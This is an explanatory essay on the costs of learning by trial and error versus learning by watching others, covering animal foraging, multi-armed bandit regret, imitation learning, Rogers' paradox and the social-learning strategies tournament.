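# Learning by trying and learning by watching: the costs of individual experimentation, social learning and imitation for people and machines

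## What does it cost to learn by trying, and what does it cost to learn by watching?

An animal, a person or a computer program that does not yet know which actions work can try some and see what happens, or it can draw on what others do, say or obtain. Biologists, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied this choice, largely in separate literatures and under different names. The usual explanation of why so many species learn from one another is that trial and error is costly and that the experience of others spares a learner part of the cost. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, traces this explanation to the theorists Boyd and Richerson. Watching also has costs, but they are harder to see.

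Taylor-Davies gives the example of a newcomer to a district who wants to eat the wild mushrooms but cannot tell the safe species from the poisonous ones. Eating a little of each kind and waiting to see what happens is individual learning, or trial and error, which biologists also call asocial learning. Learning from other foragers in any way, whether by watching them, asking them or looking at what they leave behind, is social learning.

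Two forms of social learning matter most here. In imitation, the newcomer copies what an experienced forager does, picking the same species and cooking them the same way. In emulation, the newcomer attends to what the forager obtains or is aiming at, such as a good meal or stomach cramps, and works out independently how to reach or avoid the same result. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, similarly define imitation as learning from others' actions and emulation as learning from others' rewards. In their example, which fits emulation, Adélie penguins wait at the water's edge until one dives, and the rest follow if no predator appears. The person or animal whose behaviour the learner uses is called the demonstrator, or usually the "expert" in machine-learning papers.

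### The costs of trying

The most common drawback of learning by trying is the time and effort it takes. According to the review *Animal social learning* (2016), measurements in metabolic chambers showed that black rats stripping pine cones and red squirrels opening nuts save considerable time and energy by using socially learned techniques. Rat pups learn the method by stealing half-opened cones from their mothers. When food is scarce, a solitary learner makes more fruitless searches before each find, according to *Social information use increases with decreasing winter temperature in a passerine bird* (2025).

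A trial also uses up an opportunity. Morishita and Suzuki give the example of someone who has moved to a new city and found a favourite restaurant. To try an unknown restaurant, the diner has to give up an evening at the favourite. Even if the unknown one turns out to be good, the diner has given up something of known value in return for information.

Injury and death differ from other losses because no later success makes up for them. In Taylor-Davies's simulations, an agent starts with a fitness of 5, gains 1 for eating an edible mushroom, loses 1 for eating a poisonous one and dies when its fitness falls below zero. It also loses a little fitness at every step, so five poisonous meals in a row at the start are enough to kill it. An agent that discards a mushroom avoids the risk of poisoning but gets no direct evidence about whether the mushroom was edible. Each mistake is more dangerous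 for real foragers. The California Department of Public Health (2026) counted 50 mushroom poisonings between November 2025 and 22 May 2026, with four deaths and four liver transplants, in a state that normally records fewer than five cases a year.

A program that learns from its own attempts often needs thousands or millions of steps, which makes its training slower and more expensive than training on examples, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. A robot that tries out movements can also break itself or hurt someone nearby. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give this danger as a reason for using demonstrations, but they add that trial and error may be better where attempts are inexpensive, for example in a good simulator.

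### The costs of watching

Watching also takes time, and a demonstrator's time can be expensive. But watching can be worthwhile even when it costs as much as trying, because the learner gains information from it. In the simulations in *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* (2025), a strategy that combined social and individual learning evolved even though both parts cost the same. The serious costs of watching arise when the information is wrong, or when it suits the demonstrator's situation but not the learner's.

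Copied knowledge may be out of date. A forager's list of good spots becomes less useful when the woodland changes, and so does every copy of it. Taylor-Davies summarises earlier models as showing that social learning does best at intermediate rates of change, when knowledge stays useful for a while but there is still something to learn. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread through a population and leave it no better off.

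Errors also arise as information passes between individuals, and the harm they do depends on whether they affect a single choice or change the learner's beliefs. Taylor-Davies compared simulated foragers that copied another agent's choice to eat or discard a mushroom with foragers that used another agent's opinion to revise their own beliefs. Copying a wrong choice did harm only on that trial, while a wrong opinion stayed in the learner's beliefs and distorted later choices. In the simplest environments, where two or three features determined whether a mushroom was edible, agents that perceived those features poorly survived less well if they revised their beliefs this way than if they ignored others altogether. This result comes from one model, in which agents picked their informants at random, but it goes against the intuition that thoughtful use of others' knowledge must be safer than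 blind copying.

A robot that learns from clumsy or inconsistent demonstrations reproduces the clumsiness. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that imitation is not generally meant to produce an agent better than its demonstrator. Some methods can do so, but they need an additional source of correction.

A good demonstrator can also mislead if the learner's circumstances or abilities differ. In *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings*, Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues describe 39 of the Californian cases, all caused by amatoxins, which destroy the liver. Many of the patients had previously foraged similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. However they had learned to identify mushrooms, their knowledge had been sound in those countries. Robots that learn from human demonstrations face a similar problem, because a human arm can make movements that a robot's arm cannot.

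Finally, a demonstration gives no information about actions the demonstrator never takes. An expert forager walks past the death cap, so a companion who watches only what goes into the basket learns nothing about this deadly mushroom. A machine that learns by imitation has the same problem when a small mistake puts it in a situation the demonstrator never encountered, where its errors can multiply.

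### Exploration, exploitation and regret

To compare these costs in a common unit, theorists usually use the multi-armed bandit, a model of repeated choice among options whose payoffs the learner can discover only by choosing them. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains that the name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay differently. In each round the learner picks one option (an "arm") and sees the reward from that option alone. Trying options to learn about them is called exploration, and taking the best option known so far is called exploitation.

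Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use a two-option example that can be retold with mushrooms, now all safe to eat. The near wood yields half a basket every day. The far wood yields a full basket with probability 3/4 and nothing with probability 1/4, so its average is three quarters of a basket. A forager who knew this would always go to the far wood. Suppose instead that the forager visits each wood once and then always goes to the one with the higher average so far. One time in four, the first trip to the far wood produces nothing. The far wood's average is then zero and the near wood's is half a basket, so the forager never goes back to the far wood.

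Regret measures what this costs. It is the reward lost in comparison with a stated standard, here the best single option. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(t) that of the option chosen in round t, then over T rounds

Regret = (μ* − μ(1)) + (μ* − μ(2)) + … + (μ* − μ(T)).

Each day in the near wood adds a quarter of a basket to the forager's loss. The unlucky forager spends 99 of the first 100 days there and loses 24.75 baskets. Over 1,000 days, the loss is 249.75. It keeps growing in proportion to time because, by staying in the near wood, the forager never gets the evidence that would correct the choice.

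More exploration lowers this risk but raises the cost of finding out. Both are simple to calculate for a forager who visits each wood a fixed number of times and then commits to the one with the better average, choosing the far wood if they tie.

| Visits to each wood before committing | Baskets lost during the trials | Chance of committing to the near wood | Expected regret over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
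| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 10% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2% | 2.9 |
| 40 | 10 | under 0.1% | 10.0 |

Suppose a newcomer copies, for 100 days, whichever wood a resident has settled on. If the resident visited each wood only once before choosing, the newcomer can expect to lose 6.25 baskets, hardly less than by running the same brief trial alone. If the resident visited each wood ten times, the newcomer's expected loss is about half a basket, compared with 2.9 for a forager who makes those visits personally. The benefit of copying therefore depends on how many trials the resident made, which the newcomer can't tell from the resident's choice alone.

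A learner does better still if it can see others' payoffs as well as their choices. Foster and Rakhlin show that in the ordinary bandit problem, the best achievable worst-case regret grows roughly as the square root of A × T, where A is the number of options and T the number of rounds, so four times as many options double the regret. If the learner can see the reward of every option in every round, which Slivkins calls full feedback, regret grows far more slowly with the number of options, in line with its logarithm. A forager who looks into the others' baskets each evening gets something close to full feedback from options that the others tried.

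### The machine versions

In a bandit problem, the learner makes one decision at a time and the situation stays the same. Walking across a room or playing a game takes many decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps in one attempt at the task, and a policy's value is the average total reward from following it over those H steps. Foster and Rakhlin note that the problem reduces to a bandit when there is only one situation and H = 1.

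In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error. It attempts a task, receives rewards based on the results, and adjusts its policy. This is harder when the task takes many steps. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock" in which each step offers two actions, one of them right, and the only reward comes after H right actions in a row. Random attempts succeed on average once in 2^H tries, which for H = 20 is about once in a million. Methods that direct exploration towards what is still uncertain avoid this exponential growth, at least when the number of possible situations is manageable.

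Imitation learning trains a machine to act as a demonstrator does. Gammelli and colleagues describe the procedure for its simplest form, behaviour cloning. The designer records what the demonstrator does in different situations, chooses a type of model, such as a neural network, and adjusts the model until its predicted actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The procedure uses no reward, and in the basic version the machine does not act in the world until training is over.

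In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from demonstrations what reward the demonstrator was pursuing, then looks for a policy that earns it. Computer scientists also count this as imitation learning, although a psychologist might class it as emulation.

### Where the analogy is loose

People usually have some choice about whom to copy. In an experiment by Morishita and Suzuki, participants could select a partner to learn from, and they generally preferred partners who explored little and behaved consistently. Participants who relied mainly on imitation showed this preference, while those who preferred highly exploratory partners relied more on emulation, for which such partners are more informative. A machine may have no such choice. Its designer decides whether the demonstrations come from a skilled operator, an existing control program, old logs or a mixture, and the machine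 learns from what it is given unless the designer adds a way for it to make queries.

The newcomer in the wood also learns from only a handful of neighbours, whereas a language model, a program trained to predict text, learns from the writing of millions of people, many of whom contradict one another. No single writer demonstrates for the model as the experienced forager does for the newcomer.

Demonstrators also differ in how well they can do the task. In a population of foragers, the demonstrators are themselves learners, with the same limits as those who copy them. Taylor-Davies builds the whole study on this point, since a species that perceives poorly needs advice more but has worse advice to give. A robot's demonstrator is typically a person or a finished control program that already performs the task well. Failed trials also harm different parties, since a forager who eats the wrong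 mushroom suffers for it, while a machine's failure harms its owner or bystanders.

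## If copying is cheap, why might it leave a population no better off?

A copier avoids the effort and risk of trying things out but adds nothing to what the population knows. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) models an imaginary species, the "snerdwump", in which some individuals learn directly from the environment and others copy. Natural selection made copying common among snerdwumps, but their average fitness (roughly, the number of offspring an individual leaves) ended up exactly what it had been before any of them copied.

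This result became known as Rogers' paradox because many researchers credit culture with humans' success in settling almost every habitat on land. Rogers agreed that human culture is useful, but argued against assuming that it must be useful simply because natural selection produced the capacity for it.

### The model step by step

In the original model, individual learners always find the right behaviour. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) generalises the model so that they can fail. The calculations below follow the online tutorial *Model 18*, which builds a simplified form of that version where copying is free and perfectly accurate.

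In each generation, every individual faces the same problem, such as where to find food. An individual learner pays a cost c and finds the right behaviour with probability p. Anyone who has the right behaviour gains a benefit b on top of a baseline fitness of 1. The average fitness of individual learners is therefore

w(individual) = 1 + b·p − c.

A social learner picks a random member of the previous generation and copies what that individual did. When the environment changes, every behaviour from the previous generation becomes wrong, so the copy is right only if the demonstrator was right and the environment has stayed the same since. Let v be the chance that it stays the same from one generation to the next, and q the share of the previous generation that had the right behaviour. (The tutorial's text introduces v as the chance of change, but its code and equations use it as the chance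 of stability.) The average fitness of social learners is

w(social) = 1 + b·v·q.

Offspring inherit their parent's way of learning, so whichever type has the higher fitness becomes more common.

The value of q depends in turn on how many individuals copy. If s is the share of social learners, then a fraction p of the individual learners are right in each generation, and a fraction v·q of the social learners. Once q has settled down, it satisfies

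q = (1 − s)·p + s·v·q, which gives q = (1 − s)·p / (1 − s·v).

If b = 1, p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and v = 0.9, an individual learner's average fitness is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, whatever anyone else does. Half of the possible demonstrators are right, and what they did is still right nine times out of ten, so the first copier among individual learners has an average fitness of 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, but the advantage of copying shrinks as it spreads.

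| Share of social learners | Share of the population that is right | Fitness of a social learner | Mean fitness of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| 83% | 33% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 17% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Setting the two fitnesses equal gives the share of social learners at which neither type has an advantage:

s = (c − b·p·(1 − v)) / (c·v) = 0.15 / 0.18, or about 83%.

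At that point the mean fitness is 1.3, the same as with no copying. Individuals are right in a third of cases instead of half, but this loss is exactly offset because only one in six now gives up fitness to learn.

If the cost of individual learning is 0.1 instead of 0.2, copiers save less, and their share at equilibrium falls to about 56%. Mean fitness is then 1.4, again the same as in a population of only individual learners. If the cost is below 0.05, copying doesn't spread at all, because the risk that the environment has just changed outweighs the saving.

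These figures are long-run averages and only approximate what happens in a simulation. In the tutorial's simulation of 10,000 individuals, the environment changes at random moments, and each change makes every copier wrong. Individual learners then become more common for a while, until copiers recover. The share of copiers fluctuates around 80% rather than settling at 83%.

### Why copying spreads too far

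Some copying does help the population. With these numbers, mean fitness peaks at about 1.36 when slightly more than half of the population copies. But a copier still does better than an individual learner at that point, with a fitness of 1.40 against 1.3, so copying keeps spreading until the population's gain is gone. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe such imitation as free riding and compare it to cheating on a test, where the cheat does as well as the person copied without studying. They report that the result holds even when imitators and those they copy are related to a realistic degree.

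Copying can lose its advantage when individuals copy other copiers, because the behaviour may be out of date. Every copied behaviour traces back to someone who learned it from the environment. That person lived two generations ago on average when half of the population copies, and six generations ago when 83% copy. At the higher figure, there is a 60% chance that the environment has not changed since then. Since the original learner was right half of the time, a copier is right 30% of the time, compared with 50% for an individual learner. With b = 1, this difference reduces the copier's average benefit by 0.2, which equals what it saved by not learning individually.

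The result does not depend on these particular numbers. An individual learner's fitness is the same however many others copy. If the two types coexist, selection must have brought copiers to that same fitness, so the population's average equals it too. Rogers pointed out that who copies whom affects only how quickly the copiers' fitness falls as they become more common. The same reasoning applies to later versions of the model, including the one with an AI system in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025).

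The argument depends on several assumptions. The environment has to change, so that old information eventually loses its value. Each individual can learn in only one way and cannot switch when the available information is poor. Copiers choose whom to copy without favouring successful individuals or behaviour that works, and nobody improves a behaviour after copying it. Rogers listed most of these simplifications as possible reasons why human culture is useful and snerdwump culture is not.

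If the environment never changes, the paradox disappears. With v = 1, a copy is as good as the original however old it is, and copiers take over the population. They are right half of the time, as the individual learners were, but lose no fitness to experimentation, so mean fitness rises from 1.3 to 1.5. This case does little to explain culture, because real environments change. Rogers also noted that when change is slow enough, selection should favour a fixed inborn behaviour over any kind of learning.

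### Copying first and checking afterwards

Enquist and colleagues dropped the assumption that each individual can learn in only one way. They added a third type, the critical social learner, which copies first and learns individually only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

Suppose the whole population consists of critical social learners and the numbers are the same as before. A copy is right with probability v·q. The rest of the population, a share of 1 − v·q, discover that their copies have failed, pay c and succeed with probability p. Therefore

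q = v·q + (1 − v·q)·p, which gives q = p / (1 − v·(1 − p)) = 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%.

The benefit goes to the 91% who end up right, and the cost falls only on the 18% whose copies failed:

w(critical) = 1 + b·q − c·(1 − v·q) = 1 + 0.91 − 0.04 = 1.87.

The formula in *Model 18* gives about 1.85, because it includes relearning only after the environment has changed and leaves out those who copied someone already wrong. Either figure is far above the 1.3 that the population gets from individual learning alone.

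Critical learners avoid the paradox because they add information to the population. A critical learner whose copied behaviour fails may find the right one, which the next generation can then copy without experimenting, so correct behaviour becomes more common for as long as the environment stays the same. The first critical learner in a population of individual learners has a fitness of about 1.62. This rises as critical learners become more common, whereas an ordinary copier's fitness falls as ordinary copiers do. In the tutorial's simulation, critical learners almost completely replaced the other two types. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), which applies Rogers' model to AI models trained on the output of other models, also attributes the gain to the information added by checking what is copied.

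Enquist and colleagues found that once critical learning is established, other types of learning cannot displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or social learning costs much more than individual learning. The success rate of individual learning makes little difference.

The calculation also assumes that learners lose nothing in finding out that a copied behaviour has failed. This is reasonable for a forager who follows others to an empty food patch, but much less so for one who copies their choice of mushrooms, because finding out that the choice was wrong may mean being poisoned.

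Even a small cost of checking changes the outcome. In a population of critical learners, an individual that copies and never checks has a fitness of 1.82, only about 0.05 below the others. If checking costs more than that, unchecked copying gives higher fitness and spreads until the population is a mixture of the two types. With a checking cost of 0.1, mean fitness at equilibrium is about 1.67. Once the cost reaches 0.21, slightly above the cost of individual learning, critical learners cannot get established and mean fitness is back at 1.3.

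The simulations in *Rapid evolution of social learning* (Franz and Nunn, 2009) included a cost of this kind, set at a tenth of the benefit of being right. Critical learners became common only when both the rate of environmental change and the cost of individual learning were intermediate. In stable environments, ordinary copiers did better because they skipped a check they rarely needed. In very changeable environments, copying seldom worked, and individual learners avoided the cost of finding that out.

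### Learning selectively and building on what others know

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson addressed the paradox in a 1995 paper, *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* According to Kameda and Nakanishi (2003), in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, Boyd and Richerson concluded that Rogers was right as long as the only benefit of copying is that it spares the copier individual trial and error. To raise mean fitness, copying must improve the information that a population produces or keeps.

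Boyd and colleagues describe three ways copying can raise a population's mean fitness. One is for individuals to learn from the environment when its signals are clear and copy when they are not. A hunter who happens to see how ice of a certain colour behaves on a windy day after a thaw can learn something reliable with little effort. Most hunters never get that chance and do better to copy. In their models, each individual inherits a threshold for how good the evidence must be before it relies on its own judgement. Selection raises the threshold, so more individuals copy, and only those with good evidence still learn for themselves. At equilibrium, mean fitness is higher than in a population without copying, even if most individuals copy most of the time.

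Copying can also let improvements accumulate. If a bow is reasonably good but not yet the best possible, about half of all small random changes will make it better, whereas a large random change will usually make it worse. Someone who learns alone has to start from scratch, and their improvements are lost when they die. A copier starts with a bow that earlier generations have improved and can improve it a little more. In Rogers' model, by contrast, information only loses value as it passes from one copier to the next.

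Finally, copiers can choose successful demonstrators. Boyd and colleagues imagine an archer who sees that an uncle's bow shoots further and copies its thickness, taper and sinew attachment, although only the sinew attachment makes a difference. The useful feature spreads even though the archer does not know which one it is. Copying the successful is one of many rules for when and whom to copy, and a later computer tournament compared many of them.

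All three escape the paradox, but only by giving learners abilities that snerdwumps lack. Kameda and Nakanishi tested the first, selective switching, in simulations and with people. Over a broad range of simulated conditions, populations whose members could switch between copying and individual learning had higher mean fitness than populations without copying.

In the experiment, 300 Japanese students played a 60-round computer game in which they guessed which of two nests a rabbit was in. The rabbit moved in 20% of the rounds. Students could consult a "search machine", and relying on it alone would make them right about 67% of the time. The machine was free for some students and cost others 15 yen per use, half the reward for a correct guess. Some students played alone, and others played in groups of six and saw three other members' guesses from the previous round for free.

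Students in groups earned more on average than those who played alone, but they did not find the rabbit more often overall. When searching cost money, a smaller share of them paid to search than of the solitary players, and this gap grew as the game went on. They therefore earned more by spending less, without the loss of accuracy that cancels this saving in Rogers' model. Unlike the snerdwumps in that model, the students could also change their approach from round to round.

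### Dividing the work

A population can also gain if its members learn different things. Kharratzadeh, Montrey and colleagues (2015), in *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, gave simulated agents two problems and limited attention to divide between them. When each problem has two possible answers, an agent that gives one problem its full attention always solves it. An agent that splits its attention equally solves each problem three times out of four. A hybrid learner gives one problem its full attention and copies a random agent's answer to the other.

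Suppose that half of the population specialises in each problem, a right answer is worth 1, and the environment changes once in ten generations on average. A hybrid gains 1 from the problem it studies and, by the paper's formula, about 0.82 from the one it copies, and it loses fitness to individual learning once. An agent that studies both problems gains 1.5 on average and loses that fitness twice. In the simulations, mean fitness was higher than that of individual learners in every reported condition, with a right answer adding two to six times as much fitness as learning it took away.

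That comparison makes the gain look larger than it is. An agent could study one problem and guess the answer to the other, which would also earn 1.5 on average and incur the learning cost only once. Hybrids do better than that agent too, though by less. Saving costs is only part of their advantage. When there are two possible answers, the analysis predicts that hybrids will spread even if individual learning has no cost, provided that the environment changes in fewer than one generation in three. Each hybrid copies on one problem but supplies accurate information on the other, so the population does not run short of individuals learning something new.

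### When the mix of learners changes quickly

Rogers assumed that inherited ways of learning change much more slowly than learned behaviour, so selection responds only to long-run averages. Franz and Nunn dropped this assumption and simulated individual and social learners over 200,000 generations. Mean fitness often rose above that of a population of individual learners, even though both types were as simple as in the original model.

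The population gained because it did most of its individual learning when it needed new information and avoided the burden of that learning at other times. After a change in the environment, copiers did badly and individual learners multiplied. Once the learners found the new right behaviour, copying became worthwhile again.

The gain depended heavily on how much the right behaviour increased fitness. When this benefit was a tenth of baseline fitness, mean fitness rose by at most about 0.3%. The largest gains were about 15% when the benefit equalled the baseline, and about 120% when it was ten times the baseline. A large benefit makes selection strong enough to shift the mix of learners between one environmental change and the next. Rogers' result remains a good approximation when the benefit is small, when the environment changes often, or when individual learning reduces fitness very little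 or very much. Franz and Nunn think it is reasonable to assume fairly stable environments, with fewer than one change in ten generations, for most animals and for early humans.

### When neighbours copy neighbours

In Rogers' model, a copier may copy anyone in the previous generation, but real animals often stay near their birthplace and learn from those around them. To test the effect of this, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2010), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, placed 6,400 simulated individuals on a grid, one to a cell. When offspring could settle anywhere and copiers could copy anyone, the results were close to Rogers'. When offspring settled next to their parents and copiers copied only their neighbours, copying often spread to almost the whole population and pushed mean fitness below that of individual learners.

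This happened because copiers had an advantage at the edges of groups, where they lived next to individual learners. They got fresh information without experimenting, and so had higher fitness than those neighbours. Copiers surrounded by other copiers did badly, but they were not competing directly with individual learners. The border therefore kept moving outwards, leaving a growing area of individuals with outdated behaviour. In a version where fitness also affected survival, some populations shrank and others died out. The effect depended on offspring staying close to their parents. If they settled at random, copying only neighbours made no difference.

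Ordinary copying did raise mean fitness under some local conditions, when the environment had only ten possible states instead of 1,000 and individual learning reduced an individual's payoff by at least about half of the maximum. The simulated young started with their parent's behaviour, and successful parents had more young, so there was more good behaviour nearby to copy. The gain disappeared when newborns started with random behaviour instead.

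Rendell and colleagues also tested critical social learners, which copy first and try individual learning only if copying fails, and conditional social learners, which do the reverse. Both could raise mean fitness above that of individual learners. Critical learners did well in uniform environments, but where conditions varied from place to place, a neighbour's behaviour was more often wrong for the copier, who then had to spend effort on both kinds of learning. Conditional learners had the advantage across a wider range of these varied environments. In some conditions, though, individuals that copied at random and never checked outcompeted both.

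## Which copying rules win when many compete?

Rogers and those who extended his model compared a few ways of learning chosen in advance. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) compared many more in *Why Copy Others?* by holding an open computer tournament with a €10,000 prize. Each entrant submitted a strategy, a set of rules that determines when a simulated agent tries something new, copies others or uses what it already knows. The organisers received 104 entries, mostly from academics. School pupils sent in three, one of which finished tenth.

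### The rules of the tournament

Each simulation contained 100 agents and a bandit with 100 options, which represented different behaviours. The payoffs followed an exponential distribution, so most options paid little and a few paid a lot. In every round, each payoff had a fixed probability of changing to a new value drawn from the same distribution. In the first stage this probability was 1%, so an option had about a 60% chance of keeping its payoff for 50 rounds, the average agent lifespan.

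Agents were born knowing none of the options and made one of three moves in each round. Innovate, the individual learning move, revealed a randomly chosen option that the agent did not yet know, with its exact payoff. Observe, the social learning move, revealed an option that another agent was using, with an imprecise estimate of its payoff. In the first stage, an observer saw one randomly chosen agent, and 5% of the time it learned some other option by mistake. Exploit, which used a known option, was the only move that earned a payoff, so an agent went one round without a payoff whether it chose Innovate or Observe.

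Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and the offspring of other agents replaced those that died. An agent's chance of reproducing was proportional to its average payoff per round of life. Offspring inherited their parent's strategy but none of its knowledge, and about one birth in 50 produced an agent with a different strategy. Because reproduction depended on an average, a slow start put an agent at a disadvantage. Carr, Raboin and colleagues (2012), in *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of an Evolutionary Social-Learning Game*, note that earning 10 in the second round of life adds as much to the per-round average as earning 50 in the tenth.

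In the first stage, every strategy competed against every other, each taking a turn at invading a population that used the opposing strategy. Each simulation lasted 10,000 rounds, and a strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500. The ten best strategies then competed all at once in the second stage. The organisers ran this stage under 280 combinations of conditions, varying the rate of change, the size and frequency of copying errors and the number of agents an observer saw. They then ran 1,000 more simulations with randomly chosen conditions.

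### What the best strategies did

Scores in the first stage ranged from 0.02 to 0.89. A statistical model with five characteristics of the strategies accounted for about three quarters of this variation. The two strongest predictors of success were the proportion of learning moves that were Observe and consistency in how soon agents began to exploit. Strategies that sometimes waited too long to exploit did badly. Agents that spent more of their lives learning, by either method, also tended to do worse.

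Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap created the winning strategy, *discountmachine*, which could innovate only in the founding generation of a simulation and otherwise learned entirely by observing. When Rendell and colleagues rewrote it to learn only by innovating and reran the simulations with random conditions, it came last. In direct contests between the two versions, the innovating version could establish itself only once the probability of payoffs changing reached 50% per round. However, the other rules of *discountmachine* were designed around copying, so these results do not rule out a better strategy based on innovation.

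Carr and colleagues searched for such strategies directly, using an algorithm that looks ahead to the likely consequences of each move. The near-best strategies it found spent most rounds exploiting and generally innovated little, which supports the tournament's result. But they quickly switched to innovating when the payoff of an important option collapsed, and in some conditions they innovated more often than they observed.

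An example from the same paper shows why. Three agents use an option worth 9, which two of them learned by copying. Its payoff then falls to 1, while an option that nobody knows has risen to 8. If agents copy only once and then exploit, they stay with the bad option, and every newborn copies it from them.

### Why copying paid

In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves added no new option to an agent's repertoire, nearly always because the agent already knew what it saw. Rendell and colleagues attribute the fact that copying still succeeded to a filtering effect. Agents usually exploit the best option they know, so an observer sees options that others have already selected, whereas Innovate draws from all the unknown options, good and bad.

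The size of the effect is easy to calculate if payoffs have an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A random new option is then worth 1 on average. The best of n options is worth

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

| Options the demonstrator knows | Average payoff of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 2.93 |

If an agent's best option is worth 1.5, a random new option has a 22% chance of being better, and the average gain from innovating once is 0.22, counting failures as zero. The best of five such options has a 72% chance of being better, and the average gain is 0.90. Even if 53% of observations taught nothing and the rest each revealed the best of five options, the average gain from observing would be 0.42, almost twice that from innovating.

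The advantage is larger when high payoffs are rarer and more extreme. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports on a second tournament, in which the organisers squared the exponential values. The best of five options is then worth about 3.3 times as much as a random one.

Rendell and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from filtering, and copying then did badly. With filtering, copying was beneficial even when observers learned nothing useful about payoffs, because the demonstrators had already selected which behaviours to perform.

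### Timing and old information

Winning depended partly on when a strategy copied. The finalists concentrated their learning in the few rounds after average payoffs had dropped, when a known option had probably lost its value, and exploited options they already knew for most of the remaining time. The less successful strategies that the organisers examined timed their learning much less accurately.

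The top two strategies also gave less weight to a remembered payoff as it aged. If an agent learned i rounds ago that an option paid w, it estimated the option's present value as

w(expected) = w × (1 − p)^i + w(average) × (1 − (1 − p)^i),

where p is the estimated probability that a payoff changes in one round and w(average) is the estimated mean payoff of all options. The term (1 − p)^i is the chance that the payoff has not changed since the agent learned it. If it has changed, the mean is the best available guess.

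Suppose that the mean is 1 and p is 5%. An option that yielded 4 ten rounds ago has an expected value of 4 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.40 = 2.80. A second option that yielded 3 in the last round has an expected value of 3 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05 = 2.90, so the agent should choose the option with the more recent payoff, even though that payoff is lower. If p is 1%, the expected values are 3.71 for the first option and 2.98 for the second, so the agent should choose the first.

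Fogarty and colleagues grouped all 104 strategies by how they used memory. Those that used the past to predict future changes, or gave less weight to old information, had the highest median score and took ten of the top 20 places in the first stage. This comparison does not separate the effect of memory use from the effects of other traits that good strategies shared. In the organisers' statistical model, which controlled for several of these traits, estimating the rate of change brought no detectable advantage.

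### What winning did to the population

The organisers also tested each finalist in a population where every agent used that strategy. The better a strategy had done in the tournament, the lower the average payoff of its population. When all ten finalists competed together, the average payoff was also lower than some of the lower-ranked strategies achieved alone. Rendell and colleagues call this a parasitic effect. Agents that only copy can invade a population that mixes copying with innovation, because they use its discoveries while adding few of their own.

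A population of pure copiers could still acquire new options through copying errors. At the first-stage error rate, one observation in 20 recorded a random option instead of the one observed. The observer attached the payoff it had seen to this wrong option, so it might well try it. When the organisers removed these errors, strategies that relied entirely on copying could not keep average payoffs high by themselves. *Discountmachine* and *intergeneration* still kept first and second place in the competition, where other strategies supplied the innovations.

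These results are consistent with Rogers' conclusion that selection can favour more copying than is good for the population. The harm may be greater than in his model, where mean fitness returns to its level before copying began. Strategies that hardly innovated dominated the tournament, whereas Rogers' model leads to a stable mixture of copiers and individual learners.

Besides copying errors, one reason for this difference is that tournament agents could know many options, so when one lost its value, they could switch to another without learning anything new. According to *Social learning and memory* (2023), one of the most robust findings in the field is that copying is most useful in fairly stable environments, but this finding depends on assumptions about individuals' repertoires.

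The tournament offers only weak evidence that skilful copying benefits everyone. In simulations with the finalists, average payoffs rose with the proportion of learning that was social, but the correlation was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. When the simulations had no copying errors, the correlation was −0.30. Among poorly performing strategies, more copying was strongly associated with lower average payoffs (a correlation of −0.71).

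### How copying preserves knowledge

In *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) used the tournament's simulations to test whether a population forgets other behaviours when everyone copies the same few successful ones. They distinguished knowledge, the options that at least one living agent knows, from behaviour, the options that agents actually use.

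When more than about 70% of learning was social, populations generally knew all 100 options, but most agents used only one or two of them. Knowledge could last for tens and sometimes hundreds of generations. Behaviour changed faster, because agents soon abandoned an option whose payoff was lower than expected.

To measure how evenly agents spread themselves over the options, the researchers used an index from ecology:

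J = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … ) / ln S,

where S is the number of possible options and each p is the share of agents using one of them. J is 1 if all options are equally common and 0 if everyone does the same thing. With 100 options, a population split equally between two of them scores only 0.15. Heavy copying sharply reduced the evenness of behaviour but had no such effect on the evenness of knowledge.

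Copying preserves knowledge because an option known to many agents survives the death of any one of them. Unused options also remain available when payoffs change. But a population needs some source of new options. When Rendell and colleagues removed both innovation and copying errors, the population's knowledge fell almost to nothing. The 70% threshold comes from comparing simulations that also differed in other ways, so it may not hold under other conditions.

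### What the tournament left out

The agents could not recognise one another, so they could not choose whom to copy. This excluded rules that might have changed the ranking, such as following the majority or copying the fittest individual. Taylor-Davies included both in later simulations.

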